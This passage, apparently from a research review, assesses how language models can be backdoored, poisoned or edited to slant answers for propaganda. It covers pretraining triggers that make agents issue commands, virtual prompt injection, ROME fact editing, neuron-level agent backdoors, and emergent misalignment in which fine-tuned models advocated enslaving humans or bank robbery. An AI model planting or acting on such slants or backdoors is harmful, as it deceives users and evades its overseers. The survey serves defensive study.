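| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 1.5–25.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 37.2–61.8% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance q of success, the two measures would be related by

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^32

For the middle model, q = 0.109 would give about 97%, but the researchers observed 51.9%, so the successes were unevenly spread. Some requests set off the backdoor often while others rarely or never did, and some training runs produced a much stronger backdoor than others.

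Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for breaking into a computer, but the single-attempt rate is a better guide for propaganda, where each reader normally sees one answer and a rare slanted reply changes little. The single-attempt rate was still high in the largest model, at about half.

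Post-training did not weaken this backdoor. In the largest model, the 32-attempt rate was 30.2% before post-training, 92.0% after training on example answers and 92.7% at the end. The researchers explain that the base model had not yet learned the format in which users address an agent, so the planted behaviour had little chance to appear. A developer who tested only the base model would have underestimated the danger. Standard benchmarks would not have helped much either, since the poisoned and clean base models averaged 58.5% and 58.3%. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

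The result depended heavily on the attacker's choices. The figures in the table are for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% on a single attempt. When the researchers kept the natural trigger but wrote the planted documents differently, the rates were 3.2% and 0.1%. An outsider can't test different versions of the attack on a company's unreleased model, though a state could train its own small models to practice on.

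Part of the apparent growth with model size could come from differences in the amount of training data per parameter. All three models saw the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they haven't trained one.

### Whether the studies conflict

Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five configurations, covering all three model sizes, and the backdoor never appeared in the finished agent. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough, because their documents were much shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each, or about 50,000 in total. Souly and colleagues planted more than eight times as much text with the same number of documents.

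A fairer comparison is with a run in which Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, in the largest model's data. The command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. This run used the rare trigger, which was weak even at the full dose, and it included post-training, which the gibberish models did not have. The difference could therefore come from the behaviour, the trigger or the later training.

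The main results of Hu and colleagues also don't show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters more. Every model had the same amount of data and the same 0.1% share of poison, so the number of planted documents was also the same, about 500,000. The design of Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation. Only Souly and colleagues varied number and share separately on a large scale.

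Hu and colleagues trained a few extra models that bear on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data decides the outcome. They planted 50,000 documents with the rare trigger in each model's data and gave larger models more clean data. The success rates should have been about equal if the number decided the outcome, and should have fallen as the data grew if the share did. Over 32 attempts, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, which fits neither prediction. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed so widely that chance may explain most of the pattern.

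The studies don't conflict, but they support a narrower claim than "250 documents can poison any model". For simple behaviours with an artificial trigger, measured straight after training, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. The number needed depends on the behaviour, and the researchers have not established how much text it takes for a more complex behaviour to survive post-training.

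The difference is large for an outsider who posts comments on websites. If each attempt has the 0.13% chance of success that Graf and colleagues calculated, getting 250 documents into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which automated software could manage. Getting 500,000 documents in would take about 385 million attempts, which website owners would be much more likely to notice.

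### From a fixed output to a political judgement

Most of the planted behaviours were simple enough for software to score, such as writing gibberish, changing language or issuing a particular command. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only a fixed string and can't say whether a behaviour that adapts to its circumstances would last as well. A political judgement has to adapt, because an attacker who wants to make a chatbot unsympathetic to one side in a border dispute must affect its answers to many different questions and keep them plausible enough for readers to accept.

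The planted text would also have to compete with everything else written about the dispute. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents about the town of Ellerholt, which appears in only 400 others. The planted documents would then make up 38% of those that mention the town. For a country that appears in 40 million documents, the same 250 would make up about 0.0006%. The total size of the training set might matter little, but the amount of honest text on the same subject could matter a great deal.

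Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, offer some evidence of such competition. They continued pretraining existing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The total number of statements stayed the same, so each additional false statement replaced a true one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share.

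One of their results complicates the Ellerholt example, because common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. An obscure subject may therefore not always be the easier target. The setting was artificial, since the experiment's training text contained only statements about the chosen facts and no post-training followed.

Planted opinions, however, are harder to remove from training data than gibberish. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands. A filter that looks for strange text would also miss these claims, since a sentence that praises one manufacturer over another looks like any other review.

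The belief tests are the most relevant results for influence operations, but they are weaker than the backdoor results. They concern brands and checkable facts, and they mostly compare the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers. None of these studies planted a judgement on a contested political subject during pretraining and then examined the finished chatbot's free-form answers about it.

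## Experiments that slant a model's answers on a chosen subject

Researchers have slanted models' free-form answers about politicians, companies and abortion, mostly by tampering with the models after pretraining. This is closer to propaganda than planting gibberish or a fixed command. Fairly little tampering can make a model's answers about one subject much more hostile. There is less evidence about whether such answers would change readers' minds.

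### Spin as a choice among acceptable answers

The idea dates from 2021. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) altered models far smaller than today's chatbots. These models summarised, translated or continued text, and the alteration made their output favourable or hostile whenever the text mentioned a chosen name. The output still had to fit the original article. The two researchers called this "spin", a term from political campaigning.

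Earlier backdoors forced a particular output, such as a wrong label or a set phrase, that contradicted what an unaltered model would have produced. Spin works only on tasks with several acceptable answers, which excludes tasks such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence. Two summaries of the same article can differ without either being wrong, and a spun model favours the version that suits the attacker. An attacker could also slant a model by training it further on partisan text, such as state-scripted news, but that text has to exist already. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted a method that would work for a new politician or product that nobody had yet written much about.

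Each summary was scored with ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words and phrases it shares with a summary written by a person, and with a sentiment classifier, which labelled it positive or negative. On BBC articles, the unaltered model wrote positive summaries 41.2% of the time, and the spun model did so 65.3% of the time when the name appeared. ROUGE fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. When the name was absent, 40.3% of the spun model's summaries were positive, close to the unaltered model's share. Some bad news can't be summarised both coherently and positively, and the effect varied a lot between collections of articles. In one drawn from 38 publishers, the share of positive summaries rose by just 2.5 percentage points.

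These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers trained the spun models to score well on the same classifier they later used to evaluate them. One model kept repeating the word "fantastic" as it continued a news story, which raises the classifier's score but would probably seem odd to a reader.

They also tested whether spin would pass to a model that somebody else trained later.

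| What the attacker supplied | Positive summaries when the name appeared | Gain over the unaltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples written by a spun model | 53.7% | 12.5 points |
| A spun general-purpose model, which the victim trained to summarise | 47.6% | 6.4 points |
| A spun summariser, which the victim trained further on clean articles | 44.8% | 3.6 points |

The original spun summariser had gained 24.1 points, so further training on clean articles removed about 85% of the effect. Poisoned examples transferred more of the spin, but they made up more than a quarter of the victim's training data. These results are discouraging for a state that hopes to spread a slant by publishing altered weights, although they come from one small model.

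### A subject as the trigger

Two years later, in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tampered with a chatbot so that it answered questions about a chosen subject as if the user had added a request to slant the answer. They called this unseen request a virtual prompt. An ordinary question about the subject triggers it, so the user doesn't have to type a special string.

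The researchers replaced 1% of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT then labelled the model's answers to 200 questions on each subject as positive, neutral or negative.

| Subject | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, hostile slant planted | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers, favourable slant planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
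| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

Adding 52 examples, or 0.1% of the data, was enough to make 40% of the answers about Biden negative. Going above 1% didn't raise the share of negative answers further, probably because some questions ask for a plain fact or a list of achievements. Answers about comparable subjects and the quality of the model's general work hardly changed, but GPT-4's ratings of the quality of its answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. When Yan and colleagues read such answers, they found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

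Hostility to abortion was the hardest to plant, and hostility to OpenAI was the easiest. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's view of a subject is easier to override when pretraining contained less text about it. The earlier example of Ellerholt fits this explanation, but three subjects are too few to establish it, and Churina and colleagues found that common facts shifted more than specialised ones.

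Filtering the training data worked better as a defence than telling the finished model to avoid bias. ChatGPT could pick out most of the poisoned examples because their answers didn't fit the questions well, though this worked less well for abortion and for praise of Biden. The instruction to avoid bias had almost no effect on the altered Alpaca's slant. It cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12% in an altered version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, still well above the unaltered model's 0.5%.

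### The model's builder as the attacker

Yan and colleagues mainly considered an outsider who slips a few examples into somebody else's data. A company that wants to slant its own model, or a group that publishes altered open weights, can poison much more of the data. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attacker in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, with more than 1,000 evaluations. They used the same three subjects and fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, on data in which between 5% and 100% of the examples were poisoned.

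Researchers compared string triggers, which are particular words the attacker chooses, with subject triggers like those planted in Alpaca. Subject triggers are much more useful for propaganda, because an attacker who relies on a string has to get it into other people's questions.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by 10. The unaltered model scored 0.13. The table shows the average scores for hostile slants across all three subjects and all shares of poisoned data. Ranges cover two versions of the training examples.

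| Method | Trigger | Negativity | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite backdoor | String | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 |
| EmbedX | String | 0.21–0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Subject | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Subject | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 |
| Preference training | Subject | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 |

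Das and colleagues conclude that subject triggers are generally better than string triggers at planting hostility. They suspect that a string trigger changes mainly the weights tied to a few tokens, while a subject trigger changes the model more broadly. But much of the advantage comes from virtual prompt injection, which was also the only method that used training answers written by GPT-4, a more capable model. Ordinary fine-tuning with a subject trigger did no better than EmbedX. The quality of the slanted writing may therefore matter more than the type of trigger.

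The builder can use more poisoned data, but this helped only some methods. Virtual prompt injection worked about as well with 5% poisoned data as with 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning to make a model hostile to OpenAI scored only 0.15 at 5% but 0.58 when every example was hostile. The study's four measures don't include slant on other subjects, so a model trained only on hostile answers may have become hostile in general.

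Most of the altered models kept their abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 46% and most altered ones scored within a few points of that. The main exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. It produced one of the highest negativity scores in the study, 0.61 for Biden, but that model's exam score dropped to 21%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing.

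### Why hostility was easier to plant than praise

None of the methods made Llama 2 much more favourable to anything. The best score was 0.10, against 0.13 for the unaltered model, and preference training often made the answers more negative. This may be partly because, as Yan and colleagues had already suggested, the models were so positive to begin with that they had little room to become more so.

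Das and colleagues agree, and add that favourable answers may be harder to learn. Before any tampering, they measured the perplexity of the training answers, which is lower for text the model predicts better. For Biden, it was 7.24 for the favourable answers and 5.39 for the hostile ones. The original model therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 14% in the favourable answers and 19% in the hostile ones. The favourable answers also had higher perplexity for OpenAI and abortion. This is a little strange, because the model already speaks well of these subjects. Perhaps the planted praise was more effusive than anything the model would normally write.

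The scoring probably explains part of the result too. The scale measured only negativity, and GPT-5-nano was supposed to give 0 to any positive or supportive answer, so a shift from mild approval to flattery wouldn't change the score. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers instead, and the favourable slant on abortion raised their share by 37.5 points, while the hostile slant raised the share of negative answers by only 22 points. Whether praise is harder to plant than hostility therefore depends on where the model starts and on what the researchers count.

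### What the two defences cost

Das and colleagues tested two defences that don't require knowing the trigger. CROW trains the suspect model a little more to smooth out abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next, which CROW's developers had found to be typical of backdoors. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the clean model's choice.

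CROW was unreliable and lowered the models' exam scores. After it, models with a hostile slant scored between 29% and 40% on average, depending on the method, compared with 46% for the original model. CROW removed most of the slant planted by ordinary fine-tuning but little of the slant planted by virtual prompt injection. It sometimes made a slant stronger, as when one model's negativity towards Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. It also overcorrected some favourable slants, leaving the model more negative than it was before the tampering.

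CleanGen returned nearly every score to about 0.13 and kept exam scores between 44% and 48%. It has to keep two models in memory at once, which doubles the computing overhead. In these tests the clean model was the original Llama 2, which the researchers had used to make the altered versions. A user who has a trustworthy original could often use that instead. CleanGen is more useful when the altered version has some extra ability worth keeping, and it helps little if the slant entered during pretraining and no clean version exists.

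### How researchers score slant

A simple calculation can detect gibberish, but detecting slant takes judgement, which researchers now usually leave to another language model. Different scoring methods produce figures that look similar but aren't comparable. Yan and colleagues report 44.5%, the share of answers that ChatGPT labelled negative. The 0.48 in Das and colleagues' paper is an average strength, so it could come from bitter attacks in half the answers or mild criticism in all of them. A reader would find the mild criticism much harder to notice. Das and colleagues leave a comparison with human ratings to future work.

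When researchers have compared model judges with human raters, the models have been decent at averages and poor at single answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared three judge models with three people on 100 answers about American policy, which were deliberately difficult cases. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human scores (0.626²). People don't agree with one another very well either, as *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found when it asked several raters to score the same answers for bias.

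A judge may also lean to one side. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judge models gave a clearly left-leaning answer an average score of 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. Zero on such a scale is therefore not neutral. Comparing the same judge's scores for a model before and after tampering, as Das and colleagues did, largely cancels out a constant lean.

That won't help if the judge's errors depend on the subject or the language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested three judges on answers in 16 languages and found that one applied the rule about refusals backwards. The other two disagreed more in some combinations of language and topic than in others. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had more reassuring results for international conflicts. It checked its main judge by using a second one, hiding the countries' names and asking two people to rate 50 pairs of answers blind. The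 ranking of models held up, and hiding the names made little difference.

Some slant cannot be detected in a single answer, whoever scores it. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and compare the answers. One answer might carry more caveats than the other or put the criticism last, where it has more weight, though each choice is defensible on its own. They score tone and helpfulness separately, because a model that hedges about everything would look balanced but be of little use.

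On their scale for tone, 100% means the judge saw no difference in treatment. GPT-5.5 scored 38%, and the best of the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. These are ordinary commercial models, so uneven treatment alone is not evidence of tampering. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models, and that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, whereas a similar instruction barely affected the slant planted in Alpaca.

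### Whether slanted answers change readers' minds

A reader may disbelieve a slanted answer, ignore it or already agree with it. In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called for studies with real users. Several have followed, though in the main ones researchers slanted the chatbot with hidden instructions instead of altering its training.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for two tasks. They discussed little-known political topics with it and divided a city's budget with its help. Opinions and budgets generally moved towards the model's side, even when participants held the opposite politics. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Participants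 who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. But these were single sessions, and participants had to consult the chatbot on subjects they mostly knew little about.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot to use as they liked, with a minimum number of conversations each week. For some, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, these users' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). Another group, who had one openly persuasive conversation at the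 end, moved by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the hidden persuasion would produce a swing of 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never saw a mention. The average effect is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them:

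0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

Here 0.51 is the increase in the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side. Even those people moved by only 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered few, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks in a conversation about something else seem to persuade people only weakly.

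A slant planted through training would work a little differently, since it appears when someone asks about the subject and can then affect the whole answer. One of Velez and colleagues' side experiments matches that situation better. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is probably the best available evidence of how a slanted answer can affect someone who asks about the subject, but it doesn't measure how many people would ask.

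The secret instructions also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, because users in that group were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Cruder slant can backfire. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) had American voters talk to language models about the presidential candidates. Of the 66 undecided participants, 16 moved towards Joe Biden and two towards Donald Trump. But some Trump supporters complained that the model sounded like a Democrat, and one came away liking Biden even less.

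## Experiments on edited weights, shifted features and inherited traits

Researchers have edited models' weights to replace facts and plant commands. Other experiments have found that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in general, and that a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that nobody can see in that output.

Almost none of this work concerns politics. The closest examples are prejudiced statements about gender and race and a false claim about the moon landing. The results mostly show that models can be manipulated in these ways. They don't establish how well the same methods would change what a model writes about a government.

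### Replacing one fact and leaving the rest

Researchers developed fact editing to correct a model's outdated knowledge without the cost of retraining. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the dangers of fact editing, sorts the methods into three families. Some store new facts in a separate memory that the model uses, some train a second network to predict which weights to change, and some locate the weights most involved in a fact and rewrite them.

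The third family relies on the observation that parts of a model work a little like a lookup table. A pattern of activations that represents a subject goes in, and a pattern carrying information about that subject comes out. Take an idealised layer that only multiplies its input by its weights. An editor wants a new output for one input, k, and makes the smallest change to the weights that achieves it. For any other input x, the side effect is

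change in output for x = (x · k) / (k · k) × change in output for k

The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results, as in the earlier Ellerholt example. Suppose an editor wants the model to place Ellerholt on a different river, and the question about its river produces k = (2, 1, 0), so k · k = 5. A reworded version of the question might produce (1.8, 1.2, 0.1). Its overlap with k is 4.8 out of 5, so it receives 96% of the change. A question about another town's river, with the pattern (−0.5, 1, 3), has an overlap of zero, so its answer doesn't change. But a question about Ellerholt's mayor, with the pattern (1, 0.5, 2), has an overlap of 2.5 and receives half the change, which may or may not be enough to disturb the answer.

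Real methods use more elaborate calculations to keep such side effects small. Youssef and colleagues report that ROME, a widely used method in the third family, produced the new answer to the target question in 99.8% of cases and to reworded questions in 88.1%. It changed at most 1% of the model's weights. Those figures come from a test built for harmless corrections and run on GPT2-XL, a small model by today's standards.

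### Common and obscure falsehoods

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same tools could plant misinformation and prejudice in five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the three methods, ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning, change the model's weights. The third puts the false statement into the prompt instead. It was generally the most successful, but its results show what instructions can do to a model and are little evidence about the effects of altering weights.

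The common falsehoods were about everyday subjects, such as a claim that vaccines contain microchips. The obscure ones used specialist terms from medicine, geology and other sciences. For each falsehood, the researchers asked a direct question, a reworded one, and one that approached the fact differently, such as by asking about "immunizations" instead of vaccines. The table gives the share of answers that matched the falsehood, averaged here over the five models.

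| Question | ROME, common | ROME, obscure | Fine-tuning, common | Fine-tuning, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 73.6% | 65.2% | 60.2% | 50.6% |
| Reworded | 48.6% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 36.6% |
| Approached differently | 50.4% | 15.6% | 48.6% | 31.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common misinformation is easier to plant. The evidence for this from direct questions is thin, at least for ROME, because two of the five models, Alpaca and Vicuna, gave the obscure falsehoods more often than the common ones. The large difference is in the last row. A model that has learned little about a technical term may learn to repeat a false sentence about it without connecting the sentence to anything else, whereas it has already learned that immunisations and vaccines are much the same thing. If so, an editor could make a model repeat a claim about an obscure militia or border village, but the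 model might not repeat it when a user calls the militia or village by another name.

The results also differed greatly between models. With ROME, the direct question produced the common falsehood in 90% of cases for Llama 3 and only 45% for Alpaca. But someone editing a model can test it before publishing it, and would choose one on which the edit works well.

### Prejudice, and whether it spread

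To test prejudice, Chen and colleagues edited a stereotyped statement into a model, for example that the person who is bad at mathematics is female. They then gave the model a situation involving two people and asked which one fitted the description. The right answer was always that it was impossible to tell. Raw success rates with ROME were higher for prejudice than for misinformation, but so were the rates before the edit.

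| What the edit planted | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misinformation | 2.4% | 73.6% | 71.2 |
| Obscure misinformation | 0.8% | 65.2% | 64.4 |
| Statement about gender | 34.4% | 92.8% | 58.4 |
| Statement about race | 29.6% | 92.6% | 63.0 |

These figures are again averages over the five models for direct questions. An unedited model that guesses between a man and a woman will often give the stereotyped answer by chance, which explains much of the higher score before editing. Prejudice was no easier to plant than misinformation when measured by the gain in score. The individual scores move in steps of about 4 points, which suggests that the test had only about 25 questions on gender and a similar number on race, so small differences between the rows mean little.

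More alarmingly, the effect of a single edit seemed to spread. After an edit that added one prejudiced sentence about women, models scored as more biased on other questions about gender, and even on questions about race. Youssef and colleagues cite this as evidence that editing is an effective way to bias a model. However, the score counts any answer that names a person as biased and any answer like "unknown" as unbiased, and the edit replaces "unknown" with a definite answer. A model that had only learned to stop answering "unknown" would therefore score as more prejudiced on every topic, even if it chose evenly between men and women. Some of the spread may be real prejudice, but this score can't distinguish it from a new tendency to guess.

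Chen and colleagues also found that a single edit hardly affected a model's scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They had trouble telling edited models from unedited ones, and malicious edits from well-meant corrections. Telling malicious edits from corrections will probably always be hard, since the weights contain no information about the editor's motives.

### From PoisonGPT to a handful of neurons

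In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed how an edited model might reach the public. Its demonstration, PoisonGPT, used a copy of the open-weight model GPT-J-6B edited to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon, which the company uploaded to Hugging Face. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lazare, veni foras* that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

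PoisonGPT's false claim that a Soviet cosmonaut landed on the moon is the sort a propagandist might want to spread, but almost any reader could check it. The demonstration is better evidence about distribution, because it showed that somebody could put a doctored model on the main model-sharing site and that ordinary tests wouldn't detect the change. It didn't measure whether people would choose the copy over the original, or believe its output.

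In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft planted a backdoor in AI agents by altering fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive. The backdoor makes an agent issue a fixed command when a trigger appears. In the agent model Nemotron-Terminal-8B, altering seven of more than 12,000 neurons produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases. The researchers did not see the command in any case without the trigger.

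In the main results, the success rate for Qwen3.6-27B was 51.0% with a small set of examples and 83.7% with a much larger one. The paper therefore overstates Qwen's vulnerability when it describes two larger models, Qwen and Gemma-4-31B-IT, as equally vulnerable. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and terminal work. Edits also depended somewhat on the setting. When the researchers moved one edited model to an agent program they hadn't used in preparing the edit, it produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

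The high rate in the smaller model exceeds the roughly 51% per attempt for the strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data. The models and tests differ, but one would expect editing to work better, since an editor can measure the result and adjust it before anyone else sees the model. The editor does, however, need write access to the weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that an attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

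Altering neurons to plant a fixed output would be a poor way to slant opinion, because a phrase that kept appearing in answers about one country would soon attract attention. The number of altered neurons also limits the length of the output, though this hardly matters for a break-in, where one short command can fetch a much longer program from elsewhere. The finding matters to influence operations mainly where agents could commit sabotage or theft, or where they post and send messages on someone's behalf.

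Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers then spent months formalising and testing it. An attacker who relies on such an agent may need less expertise than earlier threat analyses assumed. The same kind of agent can also help defenders. One built a scanner that flagged 91.4% of the altered test models and 9.7% of clean ones.

### Narrow training with broad effects

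Model editing aims to change one thing and nothing else, but training on a narrow task can have broad effects. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some answers advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

According to the summary of the experiment in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The last comparison is the most informative because the code was just as insecure and only its apparent purpose had changed. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would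 provide insecure code unasked.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and four other subjects. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment, and matching datasets of correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

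Subtle mistakes had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious mistakes gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the scoring treated as incoherent. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who screens training data by reading it, because reviewers are likely to miss subtle mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. They take this as a sign that the misaligned character is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model learned a representation of it in pretraining.

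### The persona features behind it

The researchers looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the harmful training, kept the 1,000 most promising, and turned each of these up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changed. This left the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

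The strongest of these represents what the researchers call a toxic persona. Turning it up in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned versions suppressed them. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes rose before tests of the model's answers showed a problem. Further training on just 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by the insecure-code training.

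In 2025 Anthropic researchers described a related tool, persona vectors, which doesn't require training a second network. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from nothing more than a written description of a trait. It collects the model's activations when the trait is present and when it is absent, averages each group and subtracts:

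v = average with the trait − average without it

Adding a multiple α of the vector v to the activations strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. Developers can also use v to monitor whether a model is drifting towards the trait.

The Ellerholt example shows a limit of this method. Tampering had moved the town's activations from (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) to (1.6, 0.3, 2.0). If the extraction gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), setting α = −1 returns the activations exactly to their old values and lowers Ellerholt's "untrustworthy" score from 1.2 to 0.2. But if the developer applies the correction everywhere, every other town's score also falls by 1, and the model becomes too trusting about all of them. Such a vector is therefore more useful against a trait that affects everything a model writes than against a bias about one town, unless the defender already knows which town.

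The textbook also describes later work that extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, a standard model of personality, and combined them. None of the vectors represents a political allegiance. Since a description is enough to produce a vector, somebody could try to make one for loyalty to a government, but they would have to test whether it captured that loyalty or just a general tone of deference.

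### A replication and some objections

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time. Models trained on good answers in the same fields did so at most 0.42% of the time, or one answer in 240.

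They also found persona features. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a single feature raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from training. But only 20% of the features they selected as likely causes had any such effect, and how much training had changed a feature didn't predict its effect on misalignment. Most of the features that changed had no obvious link to misalignment, so looking for tampering by listing the features that changed most will produce many false leads.

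Two of the features come closer to political content than anything in the OpenAI study. In Gemma 2, one produced rigid moral rules about gender and another produced the rhetoric of mass mobilisation. The researchers scored only whether an answer was misaligned, not its political leaning. The OpenAI test didn't measure political leaning either. About 16% of its 44 questions concern opinions and preferences, including one on the model's political beliefs, but the grader checked for malice and illegal advice.

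Researchers disagree about what the harmful training does. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of safety training that lets bad behaviour return. The OpenAI results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became misaligned to a similar degree. But when they used reinforcement learning, models without safety training became substantially worse than models with it, so safety training does seem to give some protection.

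A second objection is that the experiments are unrealistic, because every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment came from a language model. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training did cause misalignment when a language model turned the same material into questions and answers. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

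This is a real obstacle for an outsider who publishes web pages. Hostile stories alone may not shift a model's character, and text written as an assistant's answers appears to have a much stronger effect. But these tests involved fine-tuning finished chatbots, so they don't show what the same pages would do in pretraining, when the features presumably form.

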